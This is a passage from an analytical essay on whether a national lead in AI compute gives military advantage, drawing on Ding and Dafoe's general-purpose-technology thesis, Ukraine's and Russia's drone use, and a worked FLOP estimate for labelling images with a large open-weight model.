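Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe reach a different conclusion in *Engines of Power* (2023). They compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. They argue that such technologies have broad military effects that are slow to arrive, because armed forces must first change their equipment, training and organisation. The advantage then goes to countries with a strong industrial base in the technology, whether or not they made the first breakthroughs.

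Military AI has so far resembled a general-purpose technology, since the same family of methods steers drones, detects missiles by sound and drafts plans. It is less certain that it will spread as slowly as electricity did. Only a tiny share of Ukraine's drones had AI features in 2024, more than two years into the full-scale war, but two years is short by that standard, and orders for such drones have since reached tens of thousands. The war gave Ukraine a reason to hurry that a peacetime military lacks.

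Russia does not fit the claim about industry well. It has no strong industrial base in AI chips, yet it put Nvidia modules from the civilian market into four kinds of weapon. A country can evidently buy part of the base it lacks when the parts are small, cheap and widely available. Buying a cluster of 100,000 chips would be harder, so Ding and Dafoe's argument still allows that compute may matter in uses that need large models.

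The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds a military reason to doubt that one measure of technology is enough. It says the trends changing warfare include rapid adaptation and "affordable precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap and accurate weapons. Compute contributes little to manufacturing cheap drones, but it could contribute more to adaptation because large models can write and test software.

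The best argument that compute still matters for military AI that must respond quickly is that large models help people design, train and distil small ones. A large model can label images, generate artificial examples of rare situations or act as a teacher for a model that fits on a drone. The small model's own training compute would then omit most of the computation that made it good, as it does for distilled language models.

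The reply is right about the help but doesn't show that a country needs a national lead in compute to get it. Suppose a developer wants to label a million images with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B that can also interpret pictures. At 1,000 tokens per image, this takes

2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (10^6 × 1,000) ≈ 8.1 × 10^20 FLOP

A single server with eight H100s could do that in about three days at 40% utilisation, after someone had compressed the model to fit. The developer needs access to a large model, which can be an open-weight model from another country. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers already build on open-source software and existing vision models, so they benefit from computation that would appear in another country's total.

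A lead in compute would be a bigger advantage here if the best models stayed closed and were much better teachers than the open ones. Even then, the developer would have to wait for footage of anything the enemy had started using that week.
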